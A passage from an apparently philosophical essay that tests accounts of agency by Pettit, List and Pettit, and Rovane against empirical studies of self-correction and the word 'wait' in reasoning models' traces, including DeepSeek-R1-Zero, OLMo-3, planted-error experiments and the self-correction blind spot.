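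On this account, agency depends on how the whole behaves across different situations, including ones that never arise. Pettit borrows a term from decision theory and says that a group agent needs a kinematics, a settled way of updating its attitudes as circumstances change. For a trace, this means there must be a fact about what the later passes would have contained if an earlier line had been different. Experimenters can look for such a fact by changing the line.

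The evidence Pettit usually relies on is harder to get. In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), he argues that in practice only a group's interactions with others can establish that it is an agent, and that all the groups we recognise as agents can make contracts and commitments. A model writing a trace makes no promises, and usually nobody speaks to it until it has finished.

### Reliable functioning and holding to a norm

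List and Pettit ask whether a system reliably functions as an agent, while Rovane asks whether it holds itself to a norm of rational unity. If a model solved its problems reliably and had a filter that removed every contradictory statement before it reached the trace, List and Pettit would have little reason to deny that it was an agent, although by Pettit's distinction it would be rational without reasoning. On Rovane's account, the model's consistency would not be enough, because nothing in the system would have to treat a contradiction as a failure.

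A system might criticise itself for every conflict it finds and try to resolve each one, but seldom succeed. Rovane could accept this system as an agent. List and Pettit might not, because it could hold so many contradictory views that nobody could use them to explain or predict what it does.

The same experimental result can therefore carry different weight as evidence on the two accounts. If a model often leaves contradictions in its traces, List and Pettit have direct evidence that it is an unreliable agent or no agent. Rovane would also need to know how the model responds when it discovers the contradictions. Pettit's idea of reasoning brings the accounts closer, since a reasoning agent has to respond when it judges that its attitudes conflict. But Pettit can treat this response as part of how the system functions, whereas Rovane denies that any description of functioning captures a commitment.

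### Four questions for the experiments

Together, the two accounts suggest four questions to ask about experiments on real traces.

1. Does revision respond to error? The committee reopens a judgment because its members have found a conflict. A committee that reopened every third judgment regardless of the record might produce similar minutes, but it wouldn't be restoring its consistency.
2. Does revision change what the model concludes? When the committee reverses its judgment on teaching, it has to decide later matters by the new judgment. A model could write that it had corrected a step and then give the answer it would have given anyway.
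3. Does revision cover all the attitudes concerned? The committee checks each new judgment against the whole record, and Rovane's requirement extends to everything within one point of view. Piecemeal repair would meet neither standard.
4. Does the system revise under a norm that it holds itself to? The thermostat that shuts off its faulty sensors responds to error, changes its output and can check every reading it has. List and Pettit could accept a much more capable system of this kind as an agent. Rovane could not, unless the system also treated its own inconsistency as a failure.

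## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the origin of "wait"

Much of the interest in "wait" goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which seemed to learn to correct itself although its developers had not asked it to. Earlier researchers had tried to get models to self-correct more directly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. Without outside information about whether the first answer was right, the models did not improve and sometimes got worse. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published SCoRe, a training method in which a model answers each problem twice and the reward depends on the second answer, with a bonus if it fixes a wrong first one. This worked better, but the reward explicitly favoured correction.

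### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek first described R1-Zero in January 2025 and published a revised account in *Nature* later that year. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which is a network trained only to continue text. It then used a procedure now known as zero-RL, applying reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning the model on worked reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company skipped the fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering, and did not mention checking in the prompt.

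Training ran for 10,400 steps and used more than five million outputs. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so no output received extra reward for rechecking a reasoning step.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew longer and included more rechecking and more alternative approaches.

DeepSeek illustrated the "aha moment", the sudden rise in R1-Zero's use of "wait", with a passage from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges and squares again to get x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. The excerpt then omits some of the working and resumes at "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model goes back to the original equation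 and squares both sides as before. Every step shown is correct, and nothing is corrected. The omitted working may contain a mistake, but the excerpt is weak evidence that revision responds to error.

DeepSeek shaped the wording of R1's revisions much more deliberately. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns. For R1, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero traces with correct answers and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred first-person examples with reflection and verification, because users find such reasoning more engaging. It acknowledged that the style might also lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also wrote that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". If R1 wrote "I went up by 3 there instead of 6",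 its use of "I" would therefore be partly the result of a product decision.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Several groups had found reflective phrases in the base models they used to replicate R1-Zero, but DeepSeek had started from a different model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues ran that model on 500 competition mathematics problems with the prompt DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. They counted an output as self-reflective only if a keyword search and a language model both flagged it, and they found a fair number of such outputs. On a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of elements in the first n rows.

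The stage direction looks like something from a script or an online forum, and the base model probably picked up such phrases from the web. DeepSeek also reports that some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though it had not included them on purpose.

Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the same problems. Reinforcement learning had made it reflect more often than the base model, but they found that reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

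Liu and colleagues also question what the growing length of R1-Zero's outputs shows. They say the training algorithm divides each output's contribution to the update by the output's length. If a wrong output has a score of −0.6, each token counts for −0.0006 when the output is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.00006 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong outputs less than short ones, so wrong outputs can become longer without the model reasoning any better. When they removed this bias, wrong outputs stopped getting steadily longer.

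### Following the word through training

Liu and colleagues showed that the base model could write "wait" before any reinforcement learning, but not where the word came from or how much it matters. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models. They had 120 released or final models solve competition problems from the MATH-500 test set and counted every spelling of "wait" per 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek had not adjusted its own counts of reflective words for length, so they would have risen somewhat just because the outputs grew longer.

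The main test by Kou and colleagues used zero-RL runs that started from base models that wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. They excluded runs in which they could not get reasonably close to the published accuracy or in which too many outputs hit the length limit. That left 18 runs from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18 runs. If runs are not excluded for failing to reproduce the published accuracy, the count is 22 of 23.

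The following figures come from Kou and colleagues.

| Model and training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B: zero-RL from Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B: zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
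| OLMo-3 7B: mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B: zero-RL from the finished base model | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a planted "Wait": reinforcement learning | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because both models come from the same base. Their final scores are within two points of each other, although one model writes "wait" about once every 300 tokens and the other wrote it four times in 2.4 million. Their starting scores differ because the base model was given two different prompts, and it does badly with the first. Part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's large gain therefore comes from the prompt, but its final score is not in doubt.

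General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the exception among the 18 runs. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning the model wrote lines such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model because Qwen3's developers used a larger share of reasoning and synthetic text in one stage of pretraining, but they don't know whether that text included reasoning traces. The same training on a larger Qwen3 model left the word just below the threshold, at 0.04.

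The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every stage of OLMo-3's training, which show more directly when a model starts using "wait". During pretraining the rate never rose above 0.04. It reached 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage on a smaller, more selective mixture of text, which for OLMo-3 included reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has a similar effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from bases that didn't use the word, 13 began using it. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, even though NVIDIA trained it on outputs from a later version of R1.

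These comparisons identify the stage of training at which "wait" appeared, but not the particular examples that introduced it. OLMo-3's mid-training changed much more than the use of "wait", as the jump in accuracy shows. Still, the pattern is consistent across many models, so the traces in the training data are the most likely source.

### How reinforcement learning changes the word

Once a model has the word, reinforcement learning can make it much more common. In OLMo-3's zero-RL run, the rate rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. In a similar run on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62. The effect depends on the details of training. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own settings, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas at the same step in the released run it was 1.58 times its starting value. When they added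 a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result was unclear.

The form of "wait" also changed. Kou and colleagues borrow their measures from the study of grammaticalization, the process by which ordinary words become grammatical ones, as "going to" came to mark the future. Frequent words tend to wear down, and "wait" did so in OLMo-3. The share of its occurrences written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma, fell from 88.9% at the start to 37.5% at the end. Chains such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1.

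OLMo-3 solved one problem at three points in its training, and the traces illustrate the change. "Wait" occurs 10 times in the first trace, 16 in the second and 36 in the third, although the third is only about a quarter longer than the first. The base model writes "Wait, is that correct?", which is at least a question about a result. The final model also writes "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

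The final model's rate also depends heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6, with the same weights, raised the rate to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of the outputs reached the length limit. Such a large difference would be hard to explain if each "wait" marked a conflict the model had found in its reasoning.

Kou and colleagues also tested how reinforcement learning affects a model that has been trained to write "wait". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not use the word, on 512 correct traces containing sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more frequent, but after 400 steps it did not occur once in about three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

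Training may have removed "wait" simply because it takes up space. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's outputs had hit a limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter outputs. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among outputs that finished, the rate of "wait" still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. In a parallel run that planted "Next," instead of "Wait,", about 12% of the planted word remained.

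The parallel run also suggests that the planted "Wait," wasn't introducing a check, since "Next," can replace it in the same traces. The experiment therefore shows that training does not preserve the word for its own sake, but it is weaker evidence about a "wait" that regularly comes before a useful recheck.

Kou and colleagues suggest why the same kind of training might make "wait" more common in one model and eliminate it in another. Every token in a successful output shares the credit, so training should favour "wait" wherever the text that follows it tends to help. Whether an error came before it makes no direct difference. A model could therefore learn to write "wait" to introduce rechecking without learning to write it because something is wrong.

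### Origin and function

R1-Zero probably also inherited "wait" from its base model and came to use it much more often through reinforcement learning. This is an inference from other models, because Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning only on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. They also acknowledge that their evidence on where the word comes from is observational, that most of the series they followed are single training runs, and that all the reinforcement learning used outcome rewards on mathematics in English. They note a 2026 report of self-verification emerging in a zero-RL model with a trillion parameters, but the report does not give the base model's rate of "wait".

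Even so, the word "wait" by itself is poor evidence of unity. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B share a base model and solve almost the same proportion of problems. If "wait" were the sign of a single agent, only R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would produce unified traces, yet the visible difference may just reflect the style of the fine-tuning texts.

But where a word comes from doesn't determine what it does. The tenure committee could copy the straw-vote procedure from another committee's rulebook, and the procedure would still catch contradictions. Neither Rovane's account nor List and Pettit's requires an agent to invent its own way of announcing a correction. Inherited words can also remain associated with mistakes. In OLMo-3, "wait" was still more likely after an error that Kou and colleagues had planted than after a correct step.

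A model can also revise without writing "wait". The invented trace about n would make the same correction if it skipped "Wait" and continued with "15 is odd. A multiple of 6 can't be odd." Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes in their own zero-RL runs on Qwen2.5-Math. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" had not replaced "wait", and "however" accounted for almost all occurrences of the sentence openers on their list. Some of those sentences may have withdrawn an earlier step, while others may only have drawn a contrast. Counting words can't distinguish a model that revises without using such words from one that has learned to make fewer mistakes.

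To study revision itself, Kou and colleagues had a panel of annotators label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from the base model and some from late in its zero-RL run. After weighting, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. The later figure is very uncertain because the sample was so small, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 36.0%. Two language models also labelled the sentences, and the labels from one showed the opposite trend, a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled text from the base model as revision where the annotators did not. If the annotators are right, reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 revise more often, even though the word it used for revising came from earlier training.

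## Errors planted in a trace

Counting words shows how often a model announces a revision, but not whether anything needed revising. Someone has to check every step of an ordinary trace to find that out. Researchers avoid this work by putting a mistake into the trace at a known point and letting the model continue.

### Two copies of one solution

Kou and colleagues ran this test on OLMo-3, the open model whose use of "wait" they had followed through training. For each problem, they took the first steps of a correct solution and made a second copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both copies and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences. In the invented trace about n, for example, one copy might end with "the next one is 18" and the other with "the next one is 15".

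The hit rate (HR) is the share of copies with an error in which a marker follows. The false-alarm rate (FA) is the same share for the correct copies. The hit rate means little by itself, because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would score 100% on both. Kou and colleagues therefore combine the two rates into two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −(z(HR) + z(FA)) / 2

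The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is 0 when the marker is equally common after errors and after correct steps, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold for writing the marker, so a low c means that the model writes it readily.

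In the base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. The z-values are −0.073 and −0.845, so d′ is 0.77 and c is 0.46. The table compares these results with those for the model after zero-RL. The last two rows also count other markers, such as "hmm", "actually" and "but", and the hit rates in those rows are calculated from the other columns.

| Marker and model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
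|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait", after zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |
| Any marker, base model | about 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any marker, after zero-RL | about 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |

Reinforcement learning made "wait" a better detector of errors, though it also made the word more common after correct steps. A greater readiness to write "wait" doesn't explain the better detection. If d′ had stayed at 0.77 while the false-alarm rate rose to 25.4%, the hit rate would have reached only about 54%.

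In this run the word's connection with errors became stronger, which is the best evidence so far that revision responds to error. Kou and colleagues had expected the word to lose that connection, with false alarms rising and sensitivity staying flat.

The result depends on the model's training before reinforcement learning. OLMo-3 Think had already been fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning then changed its response to errors only slightly. For any marker, d′ went from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Both versions therefore had most of their sensitivity before reinforcement learning began.

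Even if a model writes "wait" after most errors, most of its uses of the word can follow correct steps, because correct steps are much more common. Suppose that one step in twenty contains an error and that the model responds to it as it does to a planted one. In 1,000 steps, the trained model would write "wait" after about 37 of the 50 errors and about 241 of the 950 correct steps, so only 13% of its uses of the word would follow an error. These false alarms don't count much against the model, since List and Pettit's committee also checks its record after every vote and usually finds nothing wrong.

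A count of markers also misses cases where the model works around an error without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three ways a model can respond to a planted mistake. In one example, the planted step wrongly names the Golgi apparatus as the place where cells produce energy. The model may continue with correct reasoning about mitochondria and never mention the mistake, correct it openly with "Actually", or accept it and choose the wrong answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal state can indicate that a trace is wrong while its text expresses confidence.

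### Automated judges

Someone has to read the text to find out whether a model has revised a step, with or without a marker. Researchers often give this job to another language model. Kou and colleagues used two automated judges on the 60 sentences from OLMo-3, and one of them reversed the trend that human annotators found. That judge's agreement with the human labels didn't look especially bad. Its Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.64, against 0.71 for the judge that got the trend right, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When revisions are rare, mislabelling a few ordinary sentences can reverse a trend.

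In a second experiment, which depended even more on the judges, Kou and colleagues took traces that were correct so far, added either "Wait," or the neutral "Next,", and let the model continue. If "wait" only marks an error the model has already found, adding it after a correct step should change little. According to the main judge, the base model revised the correct step in 11.7% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". After zero-RL, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. These figures seem to show that the word itself prompts revision, and does so more after training. But when human annotators labelled 40 of the continuations, the judge had caught only 26.8% of the revisions they found, and its kappa was 0.3. According to the second judge, the gap after zero-RL was about 6 percentage points instead of 15. Kou and colleagues also tried to detect revisions by looking for changed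 values, but this method failed its own check, and they call the experiment inconclusive.

Annotation is even less reliable for rare kinds of reflection. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort reasoning steps into seventeen categories, using instructions tuned on expert-labelled examples. The model's agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.811 across all steps but 0.594 when every category counted equally, because it did worse on rare categories. One of its weak categories was causal attribution, in which a reasoning model works out why something went wrong, as in "I went up by 3 there instead of 6." On Rovane's account, such self-criticism is the most important kind of sentence to identify.

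Large differences between models are less likely to result from measurement error. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) used an automated judge to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families. The judge found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of the others. If it also overcounted self-corrections in the ordinary models' responses, the real gap would be larger. The comparison shows that reasoning models correct themselves more often, but not whether they do so when they have made a mistake.

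### Errors from a user and errors of the model's own

Final answers are easier to judge than revisions, because a judge only has to compare them with the known answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, relied on this to study whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the ability or because they don't use it. Tsui's language-model judge and two other language models all gave the same verdict on 95% of 238 samples.

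In the simplest case, Tsui asked the model what 1 + 1 is and planted the text "The answer is 3" either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Only the labels that separate the speakers' turns differed. In the paper's example, the model objects to the user's answer and explains that the sum is 2, but when the answer is in its own reply, it ends its turn without objecting.

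Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot. To calculate it, Tsui divides the model's accuracy after its own error by its accuracy after the user's error, then subtracts the result from 1. Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 65.2% of users' errors in school word problems but only 1.9% of its own, a blind spot of 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that answered without a reasoning trace, including four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. Tsui also tried adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The table gives the average accuracy of these models.

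| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but usually didn't start to on their own. Kou and colleagues added "Wait," to correct solutions, whereas here it followed a real mistake, and the known answers show that it helped.

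These figures concern mistakes that an experimenter wrote. To test mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, Tsui could only present them again as the user's and count how many the models caught. The three small models tested caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so these percentages are only a lower limit on the share of mistakes the models could have corrected but didn't.

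Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. When it was negative, they corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. Qwen3-14B can run with its reasoning mode on or off. It recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies with the mode off and 84.3% with it on. When Tsui left the mode off and added "Wait", it recovered from about as many (86.8%). The network's weights are the same in both modes, so they can't by themselves explain the difference between the modes.

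Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median example contained no correction markers in most of the ordinary fine-tuning collections Tsui examined, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though more than 98% of these traces were not mathematical. It had apparently learned to reconsider its output in general rather than to fix particular mistakes.

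*RiddleBench* (2025) found a larger asymmetry in a reasoning model. When QwQ-32B judged whether flawed reasoning was sound, it identified the flaw in 17.3% of cases if the reasoning was its own and 44.1% if it came from another model. But the two sets contained different mistakes. A model that has misunderstood a riddle will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its answer, so its own mistakes may be the hardest for it to see. Tsui rules out this explanation by using the same error in both conditions. QwQ-32B was also reviewing finished reasoning rather than continuing a trace.

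### Whose error it is

Rovane holds that an agent has to resolve contradictions within its own point of view but does not have to resolve its disagreements with others. If the text in a model's reply belongs to its point of view, the model should have more reason to correct an error there than the same error in a user's message. But the ordinary models Tsui tested are more likely to correct the error when it is in the user's message.

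Such a model could still be an agent by Rovane's criterion, which requires a commitment to consistency but not success in living up to it. People also notice others' faults more easily than their own, and we don't conclude that they aren't agents. An assistant's task is to help the user, which gives it a reason to correct the user's errors, so its high rate of correcting them needn't mean that it gives the user's beliefs more weight than its own.

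These replies explain why a blind spot is compatible with agency, but they aren't evidence of agency. On Rovane's account, that depends on how an agent responds once it finds a failure. An ordinary model that writes "The answer is 3" and ends its turn gives no such response to assess. If it corrects itself after the experimenter adds "Wait", it shows that it can respond, but it needed the prompt. Reasoning models write "Wait" themselves. After a planted error in its own reply to a trivial question, Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning-plus began its continuation with "Wait," 86% of the time.

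A small blind spot shows only that a model treats its own errors and a user's alike. Rovane's account would predict that the model corrects them differently. It should withdraw its own statement as a mistake it made, but it can disagree with the user's without withdrawing anything. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference, since both kinds of correction can lead to the same answer.

Tsui measured the average difference in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the same errors appeared in the user's turn instead of the model's own. Shifting the activity towards the user-turn pattern made the models correct more of their own errors. At one strength of shift, Llama's accuracy on the word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equally large shift in a random direction had no effect. At a higher strength, Llama sometimes wrote the label that opens a new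 assistant turn before correcting the error, as if the erroneous text had come from the user.

A model that corrects a statement by treating it as the user's is correcting someone else, which isn't the self-correction that Rovane's account requires. "Wait" seems to work differently, because adding it hardly moved the activity towards the user's side, so a model that writes "wait" may still be treating the mistake as its own. But Tsui's design can't separate who wrote the error from where it appears in the conversation. An error in the user's message is followed by a new turn, in which the model has to reply anyway, whereas an error in the model's reply comes in the middle of a turn that may already seem complete.

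### Error or inconsistency

An error planted in a worked solution is usually both false and inconsistent with the rest of the solution. In the invented trace, 15 is the wrong value for n, and it contradicts the earlier statement that n is a multiple of 6. A "wait" after it could be a response to either problem. Rovane, and List and Pettit, require consistency, which a committee could have even if all its judgments were false. A model might be good at noticing false statements without comparing the parts of its trace.

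Tsui's trivial questions partly separate the two. When a reply consists only of "The answer is 3", it has no earlier step to contradict, so a model that corrects it must be using the question and what it learned in training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from R1, recovered from 85.0% of these errors. Some models can therefore detect a false statement that contradicts no earlier step.

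Other evidence suggests that models find errors by comparing written statements. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studied how four small language models detect errors in arithmetic solutions. It identified "consistency heads", parts of the attention mechanism that respond to whether the result of a calculation matches the final answer that follows. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, replacing the activity of a few of these heads made the models detect the error significantly more often. The heads had apparently been helping wrong solutions pass because their numbers matched. A model that works this way detects inconsistency, though only of a very simple kind. Even a plain contradiction can go unnoticed. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the planted step says that A is left of B and B is left of C, so A must be right of C. Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT followed this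 step and put C first.

Separating the two requires varying them independently. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) does part of this to test automated judges. One edit changes only the final answer of a solution, so it no longer follows from the working. Another replaces the correct value with the same wrong number everywhere it occurs. But if 18 became 17 throughout a solution, the line "12 + 6 = 18" would become "12 + 6 = 17", which is false and clashes with the other numbers in the line.

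Questions that depend on a simple fact avoid this problem. Suppose the question is how many legs four spiders have. The experimenter writes an early line giving the number of legs per spider and a later line giving the total, then counts the revision markers after the total.

| Early line | Later line | Is the total true? | Does it fit the early line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spider has 8 legs | Four spiders have 32 | yes | yes |
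| A spider has 8 legs | Four spiders have 24 | no | no |
| A spider has 6 legs | Four spiders have 24 | no | yes |
| A spider has 6 legs | Four spiders have 32 | yes | no |

The usual planted error corresponds to 8 legs and a total of 24. To measure the effect of inconsistency, the experimenter compares the two traces whose lines clash with the two whose lines agree. Each pair contains one false early line and one false total, so the number of false statements alone can't explain a difference between the pairs. The experiment would need many such facts, and the model would have to show in a separate conversation that it knows each one.

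The trace with 6 legs and a total of 32 would also show how the model resolves a conflict. If it revises only the latest line, it will replace 32 with 24, making the trace consistent but wrong. If it takes into account that spiders have eight legs, it will keep the total and withdraw the 6. Rovane's requirement favours the second response, since an agent has to resolve a conflict in light of everything it thinks.

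The lines of the trace with 6 legs and a total of 24 agree with each other, but they conflict with something the model learned in training and could have written. If that knowledge belongs to the point of view behind the trace, the trace is still inconsistent in Rovane's sense. A model that caught only conflicts between written lines would be like List and Pettit's committee, which checks new judgments against a written record. To meet Rovane's demand for overall unity, a model would also have to catch conflicts with things it accepts but hasn't written down.

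## What revision changes in the answer

Reasoning models often give an answer several times in a trace when solving mathematics problems, so one can fairly easily check whether revision changes the answer by comparing the first with the last.

### From the first answer to the last

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, made this comparison for eight reasoning models, ranging in size from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on problems from five mathematics benchmarks. A separate language model then listed every line of each trace that gave an answer to the problem, right or wrong. People checked 426 of the listed answers and accepted 94%.

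Kang and colleagues call the text between one answer and the next a reflection. A confirmatory reflection leaves the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong. A corrective reflection replaces a wrong answer with a right one, as in the invented trace, where n = 15 becomes n = 18. A reflection can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as when R1 moved from 720 to 240 in the round-table problem, or replace one wrong answer with another.

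Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models under 2% corrected it. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Some of the reflections counted as confirmatory don't check anything. Kang and colleagues told the language model to list every line that presents an answer, even if it only repeats an earlier one. If a trace ends with "so n = 18" on one line and "The answer is 18" on the next, the second line counts as a confirmatory reflection.

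The share of corrections is also small partly because there were few errors to correct. The table gives the accuracy of the first and last answers for two of the models. The final column, calculated from these accuracies, gives the number of wrong answers the model corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a share of all wrong first answers.

| Model and benchmark | Answers per trace | First answer right | Last answer right | Net share of errors repaired |
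|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, MATH-500 | 6.3 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| R1-0528, AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| R1-0528, AIME 2025 | 3.0 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 6.9 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 3.7 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |

Both models corrected about two thirds of their wrong first answers on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, but hardly any on the AIME problems. About 6% of the listed answers were faulty, so some of the apparent corrections on MATH-500 may involve wrong answers the models never gave, but the contrast between the benchmarks is large. The models also went back to their answers more often on the easier problems, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

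This method leaves out every revision before the first answer. On AIME 2025, R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first answer and 3,558 after it. If it counted up by 3 instead of 6 during a calculation and fixed the slip before answering, its first answer would already be right. The gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points therefore measures only revision after the first answer, and revision as a whole could contribute much more.

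### Learning from traces with many reflections

Kang and colleagues also tested what a model learns from traces in which a model keeps returning to its answer. They collected Qwen3-8B traces in which the right answer came up more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each trace after its first answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth, and having Qwen3-8B finish the response from there. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with six answers per trace covered about half as many problems as the set with one.

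They then fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. Training on traces with six answers gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and later reflections for only 0.3. When the training traces came from R1 instead, the gain was 3.8 points, 2.65 from first answers and 1.15 from reflections. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In the two models Kang and colleagues compared before and after it, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflections grew by 0.3 and 0.1.

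Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with many reflections help a model solve new problems at the first attempt because they show several ways of solving one problem. The fine-tuned models probably didn't improve by revising much more before their first answer, since they used about the same number of tokens to reach it whichever set they were trained on.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied how often the training traces corrected a wrong answer. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one Qwen3-8B trace that corrected a wrong answer and another in which every answer was right. They used these to build five training sets, with the share of correcting traces ranging from none to all. Increasing the share made little difference to accuracy and didn't make the models better at recovering from wrong answers. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right between 3.6% and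 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend as the share grew.

This may be compatible with Tsui's finding that fine-tuning on reasoning traces made Llama much better at recovering from planted errors. Tsui compared a model trained on such traces with one that wasn't, whereas all five of these sets consisted of reasoning traces. A model may learn to recheck its work from any of the five sets, and learn little more from examples in which the rechecks succeed.

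### Traces that change course

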